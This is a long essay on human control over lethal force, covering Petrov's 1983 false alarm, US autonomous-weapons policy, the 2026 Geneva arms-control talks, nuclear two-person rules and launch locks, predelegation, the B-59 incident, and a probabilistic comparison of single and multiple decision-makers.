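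The false alarm came at a bad time. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and Soviet leaders were worried about an American surprise attack. Shortly after midnight on the 26th, a siren sounded and a screen showed the word "launch". The computer reported that a satellite had detected one Minuteman, an American nuclear missile, on its way to the Soviet Union, and it gave the signal its highest reliability rating. It then reported four more launches, one after another.

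Petrov's instructions were to assess the warning and report it to his superiors. He had neither the authority nor the means to launch anything. A report from him would have gone through the early-warning headquarters to the General Staff, and then to Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader. An American missile needed about half an hour to arrive, so each minute Petrov spent thinking left less time for everyone above him.

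Within about five minutes he decided that the alarm was false and reported a malfunction. He gave several reasons for this:

- An American first strike ought to involve hundreds of missiles, because an attack with five would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles," he told Hoffman.
- The satellite system was new, and he didn't fully trust it.
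- Specialists who checked the satellite data separately told him they could see no missiles. The protocol, he said, treated them as a support service and based the decision on the computer's readings.
- Ground radars showed nothing either. This was weaker evidence, because radars can't see beyond the horizon and would have picked up real missiles only some minutes after the satellites did.

Petrov told the BBC that he had put the odds that the alarm was false at about 50-50, and that he knew he was right only when 23 minutes had passed and nothing had happened. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had registered on the satellite as the flame of a rocket. Programmers rewrote the software that was supposed to filter out such signals. Petrov's superiors first praised him and then reprimanded him for failing to fill in the logbook during the alarm.

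A rough calculation shows how Petrov could reasonably doubt a signal with the highest reliability rating. Suppose the system produces a convincing false alarm on one night in 1,000 and a real attack comes on one night in 100,000. In 100,000 nights there would be about 100 false alarms and one real attack, so a given alarm would be false about 99% of the time. If international tension made a real attack as likely as a false alarm, the odds would be even, which is what Petrov remembered feeling. These figures are made up, but they show that the chance that an alarm is false depends on how likely an attack already was, which the satellite could not measure. The small number of missiles then makes a false alarm more likely.

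The case shows that a person can use information missing from an automated system to catch an error, even when the system's output gives full confidence. A system with authority to launch on the satellite signal alone could have started a nuclear war because of a false alarm caused by clouds.

Petrov's case can't show how often people catch such errors. We would need to know how many officers in his position would have reported an attack, and how many would dismiss a real one. Petrov thought luck played a part. He told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to give and obey orders. We also remember him because he was right, and the same reasoning would look foolish if the attack had been real.

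It is also uncertain whether Petrov prevented a war. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations stated that a decision to retaliate would have required confirmation from several sources, so no single officer could have started or averted a war. Russia has an interest in making its arsenal look safe, but other people would have had to act on Petrov's report before a launch. He made his judgement at the identification stage, well before anyone with release authority had to choose, and he was one of several checks. His case is therefore an awkward example for supporters of a single decision-maker, since it supports two-person control about as well.

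### Why one person rather than two

All three arguments support involving a human, but none obviously supports limiting the decision to one person. A second person could also judge the context, answer for the death or refuse to fire. The case for a single decision-maker rests on speed and undivided responsibility.

Requiring a second operator would reduce the number of shots that the ship under missile attack could approve. The crew had about 15 seconds for approvals against the fast missiles and 64 against the slower ones, and one operator needed 5 seconds per shot. Suppose a second operator must look at each target after the first, also for 5 seconds, and they need 2 seconds to pass on the result. Each approval then takes 12 seconds, so the pair could approve one shot at the fast missiles instead of three, and five at the slower ones instead of twelve. Against drones at 50 metres per second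 they could still approve 35, so the delay would hardly matter. The two could save time by looking at the target simultaneously, but they would still have to wait for the slower of them and then compare answers.

A requirement for two people also fails if one of them is dead, asleep or out of radio contact. An infantry squad under fire can't wait for a second person's approval, and neither can a drone pilot working alone in a cellar.

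When two people must approve a shot, each can rely on the other. The first may approve a doubtful shot because somebody else will check it, and the second may approve it because the first already has. After a wrongful death, one can claim to have only proposed the shot and the other to have only confirmed it. Two people can each bear full legal responsibility for the same act, but an investigator's job is simpler when one officer made the decision and knew at the time that it was theirs.

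Defenders of the single decision-maker still want that person to have advice. A commander planning an air strike may have an intelligence analyst and a military lawyer in the room who can point out a mistake. This gives the commander some of the benefit of a second opinion while keeping the responsibility with one person. The advisers usually can't stop the strike if the commander ignores them.

### What the American rules require

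The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon is revising. The January 2023 text requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase has been in the directive since 2012, but the Arms Control Association points out that it has lacked a clear definition.

The vagueness is partly deliberate. According to the Congressional Research Service, American officials have described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and the situation. They take it to require broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of it. A captain who switches a Phalanx to automatic mode because enemy aircraft are near has probably met that standard, although nobody approves the individual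 shots.

The directive requires several people to approve most new autonomous weapons, but has no similar requirement for firing them. These weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again from three before they reach the forces. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or saturation attacks. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

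Congress may turn parts of this policy into law. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027. The draft repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association lists what that would involve for conventional weapons:

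- Human operators must be able to supervise the system, intervene and end its operation, and fail-safe mechanisms must let them take manual control.
- The system must give its controllers adequate monitoring data.
- The system must keep records of the data and logic behind its selection of targets.
- The Pentagon's testing office must check that the system works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.
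- The Pentagon must keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The draft would also write the directive's review process into law, making it harder for a defence secretary to drop. The record-keeping rule directly addresses Sparrow's problem, because an investigator who knows why a drone picked a bus can work out whether the fault lay with the designer, the commander or neither. But a human who supervises and can intervene is on the loop. According to the association, the committee did not require a person to approve each engagement, and it urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. A separate clause deals with nuclear launches.

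A committee draft is not binding, and Congress often changes such provisions before a defence bill becomes law. The testing rule also depends on an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

Neither the directive nor the committee's provisions, as the association describes them, specify how many people must decide. The plural "commanders and operators" in the directive refers to roles, and one person may hold both. A single decision-maker or a pair would satisfy these rules, and in many cases so would a commander who activates the weapon and then only watches.

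There is little evidence on practice. The Government Accountability Office surveyed ten military AI projects about the Pentagon's six principles for responsible AI and published the results on 14 October 2026. The principles come from a 2021 memo, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, stressed to NPR that a memo is not a department instruction. Six of the ten project officials had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles, and some said more access to expert staff would help.

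The auditors recommended that the Pentagon define more clearly the duties and meeting schedule of the office that oversees AI rules, and address its staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed but hadn't made the changes by 22 October. Hegseth had argued in January that moving too slowly on military AI was a bigger risk than imperfect alignment. This suggests that a principle in a memo can go unfollowed for years without anyone breaking a binding rule, though it doesn't show how often or how carefully people approve shots.

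### The Geneva review conference

Many governments want an international treaty to define the human role in using autonomous weapons. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons already covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and its member countries hold a review conference about every five years. They decide by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. In 2021 most countries at the conference wanted negotiations on autonomous weapons. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing them.

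A group of government experts spent three years on a draft before the next conference, in November 2026. CCW GGE LAWS (2025), a version of its working text, allowed states to use autonomous weapons only in line with distinction, proportionality and precautions, and called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States had disagreed about this phrase earlier in 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* lists the United Kingdom, Germany, Brazil and the ICRC among its supporters, while Austria and Belgium would have preferred the stronger word "meaningful". Russia objected that the phrase was subjective and had no general relation to international law, and the United States objected that it was new and not required by humanitarian law.

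The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after American and Russian delegates removed a requirement for humans to check targets picked by AI. The report still refers to human judgement and control, but states don't agree on what those terms require. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said for the record that they create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct human control over a weapon. Under that reading, an operator on the loop would be enough, and some stages might need no operator at all.

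The conference opened on 16 November and ended before dawn on Saturday the 21st. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. Anews reported that the expert group will also recommend the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should be a binding protocol.

Magnus Løvold of the advocacy group Lex International, who followed the drafting closely, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. A clear majority supported it early in the week. By Friday night "protocol" had become "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the text still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". An hour and a half later both were gone because Russia had objected. Løvold has a side in the dispute, but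 other accounts agree on the main point. Yeni Şafak, relaying the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reported that the conference president attributed the change of verb to delegations that refused to "negotiate".

The ICRC had wanted an immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest. In a statement quoted by the Los Angeles Times, it contrasted autonomous weapons with a bullet, whose path is predictable. The ICRC also pointed to a UN General Assembly committee resolution in October, in which 163 states called for negotiations.

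Russia did not want any negotiations, and its delegation reportedly claimed to have no instructions from Moscow that would allow them. Diplomats accused the Russians of deliberately dragging out the talks, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which relays a report in The Guardian. The same diplomats said the American delegation looked for a text everyone could accept. The United States told the conference that Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons, but it would not support a binding treaty.

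Britain's position is less clear. The Guardian's report, as relayed by RBC-Ukraine, lists the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that opposed a new binding law and preferred a voluntary agreement. But it also describes European and NATO states as supporting or open to a new protocol. If the list is right, Britain wanted states to endorse human judgement and control without making this a new legal obligation.

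Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the convention, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. They wouldn't need Russian or American consent, but the treaty would bind only the states that joined it.

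## The case for two people and positive control

A bomber crewman, missile officer or general with a working nuclear weapon could start a war through illness, anger or a misread message. Two-person control and positive control, which requires an authenticated order, are meant to prevent that. Both ideas developed in the United States between 1945 and the late 1960s, as more people gained access to nuclear weapons.

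### Before there were locks

In the summer of 1945 no rule reserved the use of the atomic bomb for the president. Knight-Boyle's history of American launch authority, *All the King's Weapons*, shows that the secretary of war and the army chief of staff, George Marshall, approved the order to bomb Hiroshima. President Truman knew of the plan and did not stop it. On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Marshall learned from a memo that a third bomb would be ready within about a week. He wrote on the memo that nobody was to release the bomb over Japan without "express authority from the President".

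Truman then kept the bombs in civilian custody. In July 1948 he told his defence secretary that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. The bombs had no locks yet, so whoever held one could detonate it, and Truman could control their use only by controlling who had them. That September the National Security Council adopted the rule that the president decides whether to use them. Presidential sole authority therefore began as a restraint on the armed forces, although people now defend it mostly as a way to act fast.

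Civilian custody was hard to combine with readiness. In the late 1940s Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers, expected to need 40 to 45 days to go to war. By 1957 it had cut that to two hours and was aiming for 15 minutes. A crew can't take off in 15 minutes if its bomb is in a civilian depot, so the weapons moved to the air bases, where many more people could reach them.

Fred Iklé, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, then an Air Force think tank, studied this danger in a memorandum of 15 October 1958, *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*. He proposed putting locks on the weapons and making more use of sensors that keep a weapon from firing until they detect the conditions of real use, such as the acceleration of a missile launch. Such a sensor would stop a disturbed guard in a storage bunker, but not a pilot who drops the bomb on a city. The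 Isegoria blog post *Nuclear Explosion* quotes what appears to be Iklé's recollection that, before 1957, one man alone could sometimes have set off a weapon.

No such detonation had ever happened, which made the risk hard to estimate. Albert Madansky, a statistician who worked on the study, argued that a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose 3,000 airmen have each had access to a weapon for a year and none has set one off. The yearly chance per person could still be as high as one in a thousand, because at that rate a clean record would occur about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At the same rate, another year with the same number of airmen would bring three detonations on average. These numbers are invented, but they show why planners didn't want to wait for an accident before adding safeguards.

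### The decision to lock the weapons

Kennedy inherited thousands of American nuclear weapons in Europe, some mounted on allies' aircraft and missiles. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, he and his adviser McGeorge Bundy stopped sending more until there were plans to fit them with locks. Officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that a psychotic soldier might try to fire one.

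Kennedy signed the decision on 6 June 1962. It survives as the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), together with a memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock that keeps a weapon from being armed without a code held elsewhere. Wiesner listed four things such a lock might do, from the easiest to the hardest:

- It could stop a single psychotic individual. Wiesner thought existing measures already did this in part.
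- It could meet the legal and political requirement that the United States control its own weapons.
- It could prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops during a crisis or a battle.
- It could make a weapon useless to a group or a foreign power that seized it by force. Wiesner thought this would need a further device to destroy the weapon if somebody tried to bypass the lock.

Wiesner laid out five programmes. The smallest covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert. Kennedy chose the largest, which covered all the weapons assigned to NATO, including those for American forces. It would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

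Larger warheads and aircraft bombs were to get an electromechanical lock that opened when it received a preset number. Where this lock didn't fit, technicians would cover the arming socket with a combination lock or keep the arming plug in a safe that could destroy its contents. Wiesner had no hardware to offer for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon small enough for a front-line infantry unit, although being so close to the enemy made it an obvious candidate for a lock.

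He also assured Kennedy that the locks need not slow anybody down. Any level of command could hold the combination, and in an emergency even the American custodian beside the weapon could have it. That made the programme easier for generals to accept, but the locks gave little protection against anyone who knew the combination.

In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the European locks precedence over other programmes. Long-range missiles based in the United States were handled separately. Papers published as the *Fletcher Committee Report* (2016) show that a study group examined the Minuteman missile in August 1961, and that its agenda included protection against inadvertent and unauthorised launch. Two years later the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on coded locks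 for the missile until a feasibility report was ready.

### How a Minuteman crew launches

The Minuteman is the American land-based nuclear missile. Its crews don't sit beside the missiles. As the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Safing US Nuclear Missiles* (2015) describes, two officers work in an underground launch centre that controls ten silos, each at least three miles from the next. Five launch centres make up a squadron, according to Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)*. Delta One, a disused launch centre in South Dakota, is now a museum, and the National Park Service's *EWO Countdown* describes how a launch from there would have gone. The National Museum of the US Air Force's *Launching Missiles* gives much the same sequence:

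1. A coded order arrives. Both officers check it against a sealed authentication card, which they keep in a safe with two locks. Each officer can open only one of the locks.
2. If they agree that the order is genuine, they open a small red safe that holds the two launch keys. At the start of each shift, the National Park Service notes, both members of the new crew put their own padlocks on this box.
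3. The officers strap themselves into their chairs and insert the keys. The commander reads out the codes and the deputy repeats them.
4. They turn their keys at the same moment. The key switches are 12 feet apart, so one person can't turn both.
5. The turned keys count as one "launch vote". A second vote must come from another launch centre or from an airborne command post.
6. Explosive gas generators push open the 80-ton doors of the silos, and the missiles launch.

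The procedure would have taken the crew less than five minutes. In newer launch centres the two officers sit side by side, so distance no longer prevents one of them from firing alone. *The myth of the big red button*, from F.E. Warren Air Force Base, explains that the crew must instead turn a key and three other switches at the same time, which one person cannot do with two hands.

The second vote means that a launch from the ground takes at least four people in two places, so no crew can fire the missiles alone. A crew that suspects something is wrong can try to inhibit a launch, but several other centres together can override it. Letting any single crew stop a launch would give more protection against false releases. The Air Force gave up that protection so that one frightened or disloyal crew couldn't disable part of the deterrent.

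Wellerstein (2018), in *Two-man rule*, quotes the Air Force's aim that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". The rule covers maintenance as well as launches, since a technician alone with a warhead could do great harm without a launch order.

### Bombers and submarines

Bombers pose a different problem, because they have to take off early to survive an attack on their bases. In the late 1950s crews could be in the air seven minutes after the alarm, long before anybody could be sure that an attack was real. Time's *Fail Safe* describes the solution, in which a bomber that took off on an alert flew towards its target only as far as a set point and turned back unless a coded follow-up order reached it there. The Air Force took the principle from devices such as the dead man's throttle on a train, which stops the engine if the driver collapses.

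As with a weapon that has a human in the loop, the default is not to attack. If jamming, a broken radio or an indecisive president keeps the order from reaching the bomber, it returns home. The drawback is that the crew may not release their weapons when the attack is real but the order doesn't get through. The arrangement also depended on discipline at first, because the rule that crews could arm their weapons only beyond the set point came several years before Kennedy's decision on locks.

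A missile can't turn back, so a land-based force has to do all its checking before launch. Submarines have longer to check because an enemy can't easily find them, but they are harder to communicate with because seawater blocks most radio signals. On an American missile submarine, officers authenticate the order together. The captain and the executive officer must both accept it, and the captain and the weapons officer must then take separate actions to launch.

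For decades this teamwork was the main barrier to an unauthorised launch from a submarine. The Navy was reluctant to depend on a code from ashore, because an attack that destroyed the capital could also have stopped the code from arriving. According to Knight-Boyle, submarine crews did not fully lose the technical ability to launch without outside contact until 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting a coded control device. British submarines are still understood to carry no such lock, so their crews could fire without a code from London.

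### Which threat each measure meets

The safeguards overlap, but each was designed with a particular danger in mind.

| Measure | Main threat it meets | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Two officers check each order | Mistake, when one person misreads a message | Both officers misread it in the same way |
| Keys or switches that one person can't work | Malice or illness in one officer | Two officers conspire, or one forces the other |
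| A vote from a second launch centre | Malice by a whole crew | Two crews conspire |
| Authentication codes | A forged order | A forger has stolen valid codes |
| Coded lock on the weapon | Theft, or use by the people guarding it | A thief has the code, or the skill and time to bypass the lock |
| Second order for bombers | Mistake, when a false alarm sends them up | A crew flies on regardless and can arm its weapons |
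| Screening of personnel | Malice or illness | A condition develops that nobody notices |

The two-person rule protects best against a lone wrongdoer. It protects less against mistakes, because two people with the same training who look at the same screen may make the same one. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that extra safeguards can make a system less safe, for instance when each person relies on the other to be careful. Crews have also broken the rule.

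Like other controls on ability, the rule doesn't stop an order that is genuine but mistaken, because nobody in the launch centre has the job of asking whether the president is right.

### Were the codes all zeros?

Bruce Blair, who served as a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s and later became a leading critic of American nuclear procedures, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had objected to the coded locks on its Minuteman missiles and had quietly set every code to eight zeros. He said that the crews' checklist required them to confirm that no other digits had been dialled in, and that this lasted until 1977. He also reported that Robert McNamara, who had pushed for the locks as defence secretary, was outraged when Blair told him about it decades later.

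In a statement to Congress that Foreign Policy reported in 2014, the Air Force denied that crews had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. Blair stood by his account, and no public document settles the matter. He knew the checklist first-hand, while the Air Force had the records but also a reason to avoid embarrassment.

If Blair was right, the locks did almost nothing for more than a decade. The two keys and the second launch centre would still have prevented one officer from firing alone, but four officers in two centres could have agreed to launch without a code from above. The claim is plausible partly because commanders had a motive. If the code had failed to arrive after a surprise attack, the missiles would have been useless in their silos, so an officer who cared most about "always" would have seen the lock as a danger.

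### Predelegation

The same worry lay behind predelegation. President Eisenhower began narrowly in April 1956, when he allowed air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against enemy bombers attacking American territory. Two months earlier he had asked his advisers whether a commander in the field would not use every weapon he had if his radar showed "a flock of enemy bombers" about to attack.

In 1959 Eisenhower approved wider instructions that let certain commanders order nuclear strikes in response to a major attack, but only if they had no time or no means to reach the president. Knight-Boyle shows that Eisenhower worried about delegating too much authority and helped draft the instructions himself.

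The conditions left the commander to judge whether an attack was major and how long to keep trying the telephone. In January 1961 Bundy warned Kennedy that a subordinate who faced substantial Russian military action and couldn't reach him "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy nevertheless left the instructions in place.

Another set of orders, codenamed Furtherance, called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. The response could have hit China even if it had nothing to do with the attack. In October 1968 every adviser at a meeting with President Johnson recommended changes, and he agreed. Under the new orders, commanders were to answer a conventional attack with conventional forces only.

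Later presidents withdrew more of this authority. The last formal case seems to have ended in 1992. Until then, the commander of North American air defence had permission, under strict conditions, to use low-yield weapons against attackers. Much about these policies is still secret, so nobody outside government can be certain that none remain. General Robert Kehler, who once led the American nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that officials had gradually recognised that "the risks outweighed the benefits".

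Better technology made it easier to give up predelegation. Early-warning systems gave presidents more notice of an attack, and better communications made it more likely that their orders would get through. Predelegation had made retaliation more certain but increased the risk of unauthorized use, and the United States stopped accepting that risk once it had other ways to reach its forces. A new nuclear state with few warning systems and a vulnerable capital may still think the risk is worth taking.

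### B-59 and Vasili Arkhipov

The best-known case for a second officer comes from a Soviet submarine without a coded lock. On 27 October 1962, near the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers and aircraft were hunting the B-59 in the Atlantic and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. The Americans didn't know that the submarine carried one torpedo with a nuclear warhead. Its batteries were nearly flat, the air was foul and very hot, and the crew had been out of touch with Moscow.

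In the popular version, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun and wanted to fire the nuclear torpedo. The political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, agreed. A launch needed the consent of a third man, Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, who happened to be aboard. Arkhipov refused, and the submarine surfaced.

The witnesses tell a somewhat different story. The main source for the captain's outburst is Vadim Orlov, who led a radio intelligence team on the submarine and whose account appeared in Russia in 2002. He remembered Savitsky ordering the crew to prepare the torpedo and shouting that they would sink the American ships even if they died themselves. Savitsky then conferred with Arkhipov and Maslennikov, controlled his anger and decided to surface. Orlov described a conversation rather than a vote, and it isn't clear how much of the change was due to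 Arkhipov. Some other veterans of the mission have doubted that Savitsky gave that order.

In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov himself placed the danger at a different moment and did not claim to have vetoed a launch. He described American aircraft flying low over the submarine after it had surfaced, firing past its conning tower and dazzling the men on the bridge with searchlights. He said a captain could easily have taken this for an attack and dived.

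Accounts also differ on who had authority to fire. The written orders seem to have required permission from Moscow. But Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine on the mission, recalled that before they sailed, an admiral told the captains they could use the torpedo if an attack holed the hull. If Ketov remembered correctly, the captains had something like predelegated authority, given orally. Popular accounts often include a rule that three officers had to agree, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the captain's anger.

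Even the cautious version gives some support to the case for two people. An exhausted captain with a nuclear weapon and no contact with his superiors seems to have calmed down after talking to others. It helped that Arkhipov held the same rank as Savitsky and a senior post in the brigade, so he could contradict the captain in a way that a junior officer perhaps could not. Under the two-person rule, a lieutenant and a captain count as two people, although the lieutenant may find it very hard to say no.

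As with Petrov, one case doesn't show how often a second officer would calm a captain rather than urge him on. If the popular version is right, Maslennikov, who was also a second officer, agreed to fire.

### A valid order from one person

In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and discharged him in 1975. Its position had some logic, because if each launch officer could refuse any order that seemed unwise, no president or enemy could count on the missiles, and junior officers would be making national policy. But Hering had identified the one step in the chain that didn't require a second person's agreement, the president's decision to launch.

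The president can order a nuclear strike, as Knight-Boyle puts it, "even if every advisor in the room objects". No law requires the president to consult anyone. The codes the president carries only prove identity, and not always reliably. After the attempt on Ronald Reagan's life in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the code card in a pocket, and the FBI recovered the card from a rubbish bin. In a poll by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carnegie Corporation, 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority.

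Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, reports that William Perry, defence secretary in the 1990s, has said the secretary cannot block a reckless order, though many people assume he could. The secretary advises, and a determined president can go around him. The military has a duty to refuse illegal orders, which officials have pointed to more recently. But lawyers check the prepared strike plans in advance, so an officer ordered to carry one out would have to argue that a plan already judged lawful had become unlawful in the circumstances.

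### A second consent at the top

The idea of requiring a second consent is older than sole authority. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States and Britain promised not to use atomic weapons against anyone else "without each other's consent". Congress effectively ended the arrangement with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and Truman refused to restore it when British leaders asked. Later agreements promised allies only conditional consultation. A 1962 NATO text, for example, promised it "if time permits".

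Proposals since the 1970s would put the second consent inside the American government. Wellerstein reviews several of them:

- In 1972 the congressman Ron Dellums proposed that Congress must authorise any first use of nuclear weapons. A bill of 2017 by Edward Markey and Ted Lieu would have required a declaration of war that expressly allowed a nuclear strike.
- In 1975 Jeremy Stone, president of the Federation of American Scientists, proposed that a majority of a committee of about a dozen congressional leaders must agree to first use.
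- In 2018 Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter proposed that the two officials next in line for the presidency must consent, which usually means the vice president and the speaker of the House. If nobody could reach them in time, the president could decide alone.
- Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed that the attorney general must confirm that an order is lawful.
- The simplest version would give the defence secretary the veto that many people think the office already has.

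The usual objection is delay. A missile from Russia would arrive in about half an hour, and detecting it, assessing the warning and reaching the president would take part of that time. A president who wanted to launch the land-based missiles before they were destroyed might have only minutes, and finding the speaker of the House could take all of them.

Peter Feaver distinguishes cases in which the military wakes up the president, because an attack seems to be on its way, from cases in which the president wakes up the military. When a president decides to strike first, the United States chooses the moment, and an hour spent on a second opinion would rarely matter. The objection about delay therefore has much less force against a rule limited to first use.

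But a rule limited to first use would probably not stop a president who launches because of a false alarm, since he believes the enemy has already fired. The proposals that avoid delay therefore don't cover the case in which a mistake about facts is most likely. To solve this, Blair wanted the United States to phase out its land-based missiles and rely on weapons that could survive an attack, so that a president would never need to decide within minutes.

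Requiring three people to agree could also make the arsenal more vulnerable to decapitation, an attack that kills or isolates the leaders, because an enemy might paralyse it by killing one of them. Even without an attack, the three may be hard to reach in time. If each can be reached with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, all three will be available only about 73% of the time. Wellerstein suggests that the system could revert to one person under conditions fixed in advance, which would give an enemy less reason to attack the leaders. Someone would then have to decide that the others were out of reach, and a president impatient to fire should not make that decision.

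Opponents also argue that Congress can't add a second vote because the Constitution makes the president commander in chief. Wellerstein finds this less clear. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and doesn't mention nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act covers transferring weapons to the military, which is different from using them. Two civilians could also hold the authority jointly without ending civilian control.

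Rudesill's proposal in *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control* is more modest. Congress already regulates how presidents decide on covert operations and foreign surveillance, and he thinks it could do the same for nuclear weapons. When no attack is imminent, his law would have the president use the available time to weigh nuclear and non-nuclear options with the relevant officials. Nobody would gain a formal veto. Rudesill admits that it might be impossible to stop a committed rogue president, but he thinks the law would give officers firmer grounds to resist an impulsive order.

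Defenders of the present system sometimes reply that advisers and generals would refuse an insane order anyway. Wellerstein asks why, in that case, the veto should not be formal. An informal veto depends on which officer answers the telephone, and it requires a soldier to overrule an elected civilian. It might also stop only obviously insane orders. A poor decision made during a real crisis, and urged by aggressive advisers, would look much like a reasonable one.

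He is less sure how many people should share the decision. A small group may agree too easily. In a large group, each member may feel less responsible for the outcome, and the group may be unable to act. Congress is not a reliable check either, because some of its members have been more eager for war than the president they were supposed to restrain.

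## How a second decision-maker changes the odds of error

A second person who must approve a launch can stop a mistaken one, but can also block a necessary one. Whether the second person does more good than harm depends mainly on how often alerts are genuine, how much harm each error causes and how often the two people make the same mistake.

### Both must agree, or either may fire

Suppose an alert reaches a two-person crew that must decide whether to fire. If the alert is false, each person wrongly approves the shot with probability *a*. If it is genuine, each wrongly refuses with probability *b*. Assume for now that they judge independently, so a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely.

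Suppose a person who decides alone has a false release rate of *a* and a missed release rate of *b*. If two such people must agree before firing, a false release takes two wrongful approvals, which has a probability of *a*². But the crew responds to a genuine attack only if both approve, which has a probability of (1 − *b*)², so the chance of a missed release is 1 − (1 − *b*)², or 2*b* − *b*². If either person may fire without the other, one wrongful approval is enough for a false release, and a missed release takes two wrongful refusals.

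| Rule | False release | Missed release | If *a* = *b* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person decides | *a* | *b* | 5% false, 5% missed |
| Both must agree | *a*² | 2*b* − *b*² | 0.25% false, 9.75% missed |
| Either may fire | 2*a* − *a*² | *b*² | 9.75% false, 0.25% missed |

With these invented error rates, requiring agreement cuts false releases by a factor of 20 and nearly doubles missed ones.

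Sah and Stiglitz's *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) examines how an organisation's structure affects how often it accepts bad projects and rejects good ones. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, any one unit can approve it. Two missile officers who must both turn their keys form a small hierarchy, while two drone pilots who can each attack the same truck form a polyarchy. The better structure depends on how harmful each error is, as *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) explains in a summary of this work.

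People are more likely to approve an action when the evidence for it is stronger. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026), an article on strategic decisions in firms, represents each group member by a curve showing how likely they are to approve a project of a given quality. If the group needs unanimity, multiplying the members' curves gives the group's curve. Suppose an alert is so ambiguous that each of two officers would approve a launch half the time. They would launch 25% of the time if they had to agree and 75% of the time if either could act alone. If each would approve 99% of the time, those figures rise to 98% and 99.99%. The choice of rule therefore matters most in doubtful cases, where requiring agreement has much the same effect as requiring stronger evidence.

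A commander could also require one person to have stronger evidence before firing, which would lower *a* and raise *b*. A second person improves on that only by adding information, such as by noticing something on the screen that the first overlooked.

A larger group can reduce both errors at once. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) studies how large a committee should be and how many members should have to agree. If two out of three people must approve, and each errs 5% of the time, both error rates fall to about 0.7%. The third person has to vote only when the first two disagree, which happens in 9.5% of cases. The rule also makes it easier to assemble enough people. If each of three officials can be reached 90% of the time, at least two are available 97% of the time, compared with 73% for all three. However, three people need training and access to the weapon,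 and settling a disagreement takes longer.

### The unilateralist's curse

When each person can fire alone, the risk of a mistaken launch rises with the number of people. If ten people can each fire, and each independently approves 5% of false alerts, a false alert leads to a launch about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this general problem the unilateralist's curse. They imagine several agents who all want the common good and can each undertake an initiative that affects everybody. If each acts on their own judgement, the initiative will go ahead more often than it should, because one overly optimistic agent is enough to start it. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this with the winner's curse at auctions, where the winning bidder may well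 be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone when any one of several people could take the action. People can follow it by discussing the decision first, holding a vote or deferring to the others. A two-key launch system enforces a strict version of the principle, since one officer can't launch alone even if convinced that the other is wrong.

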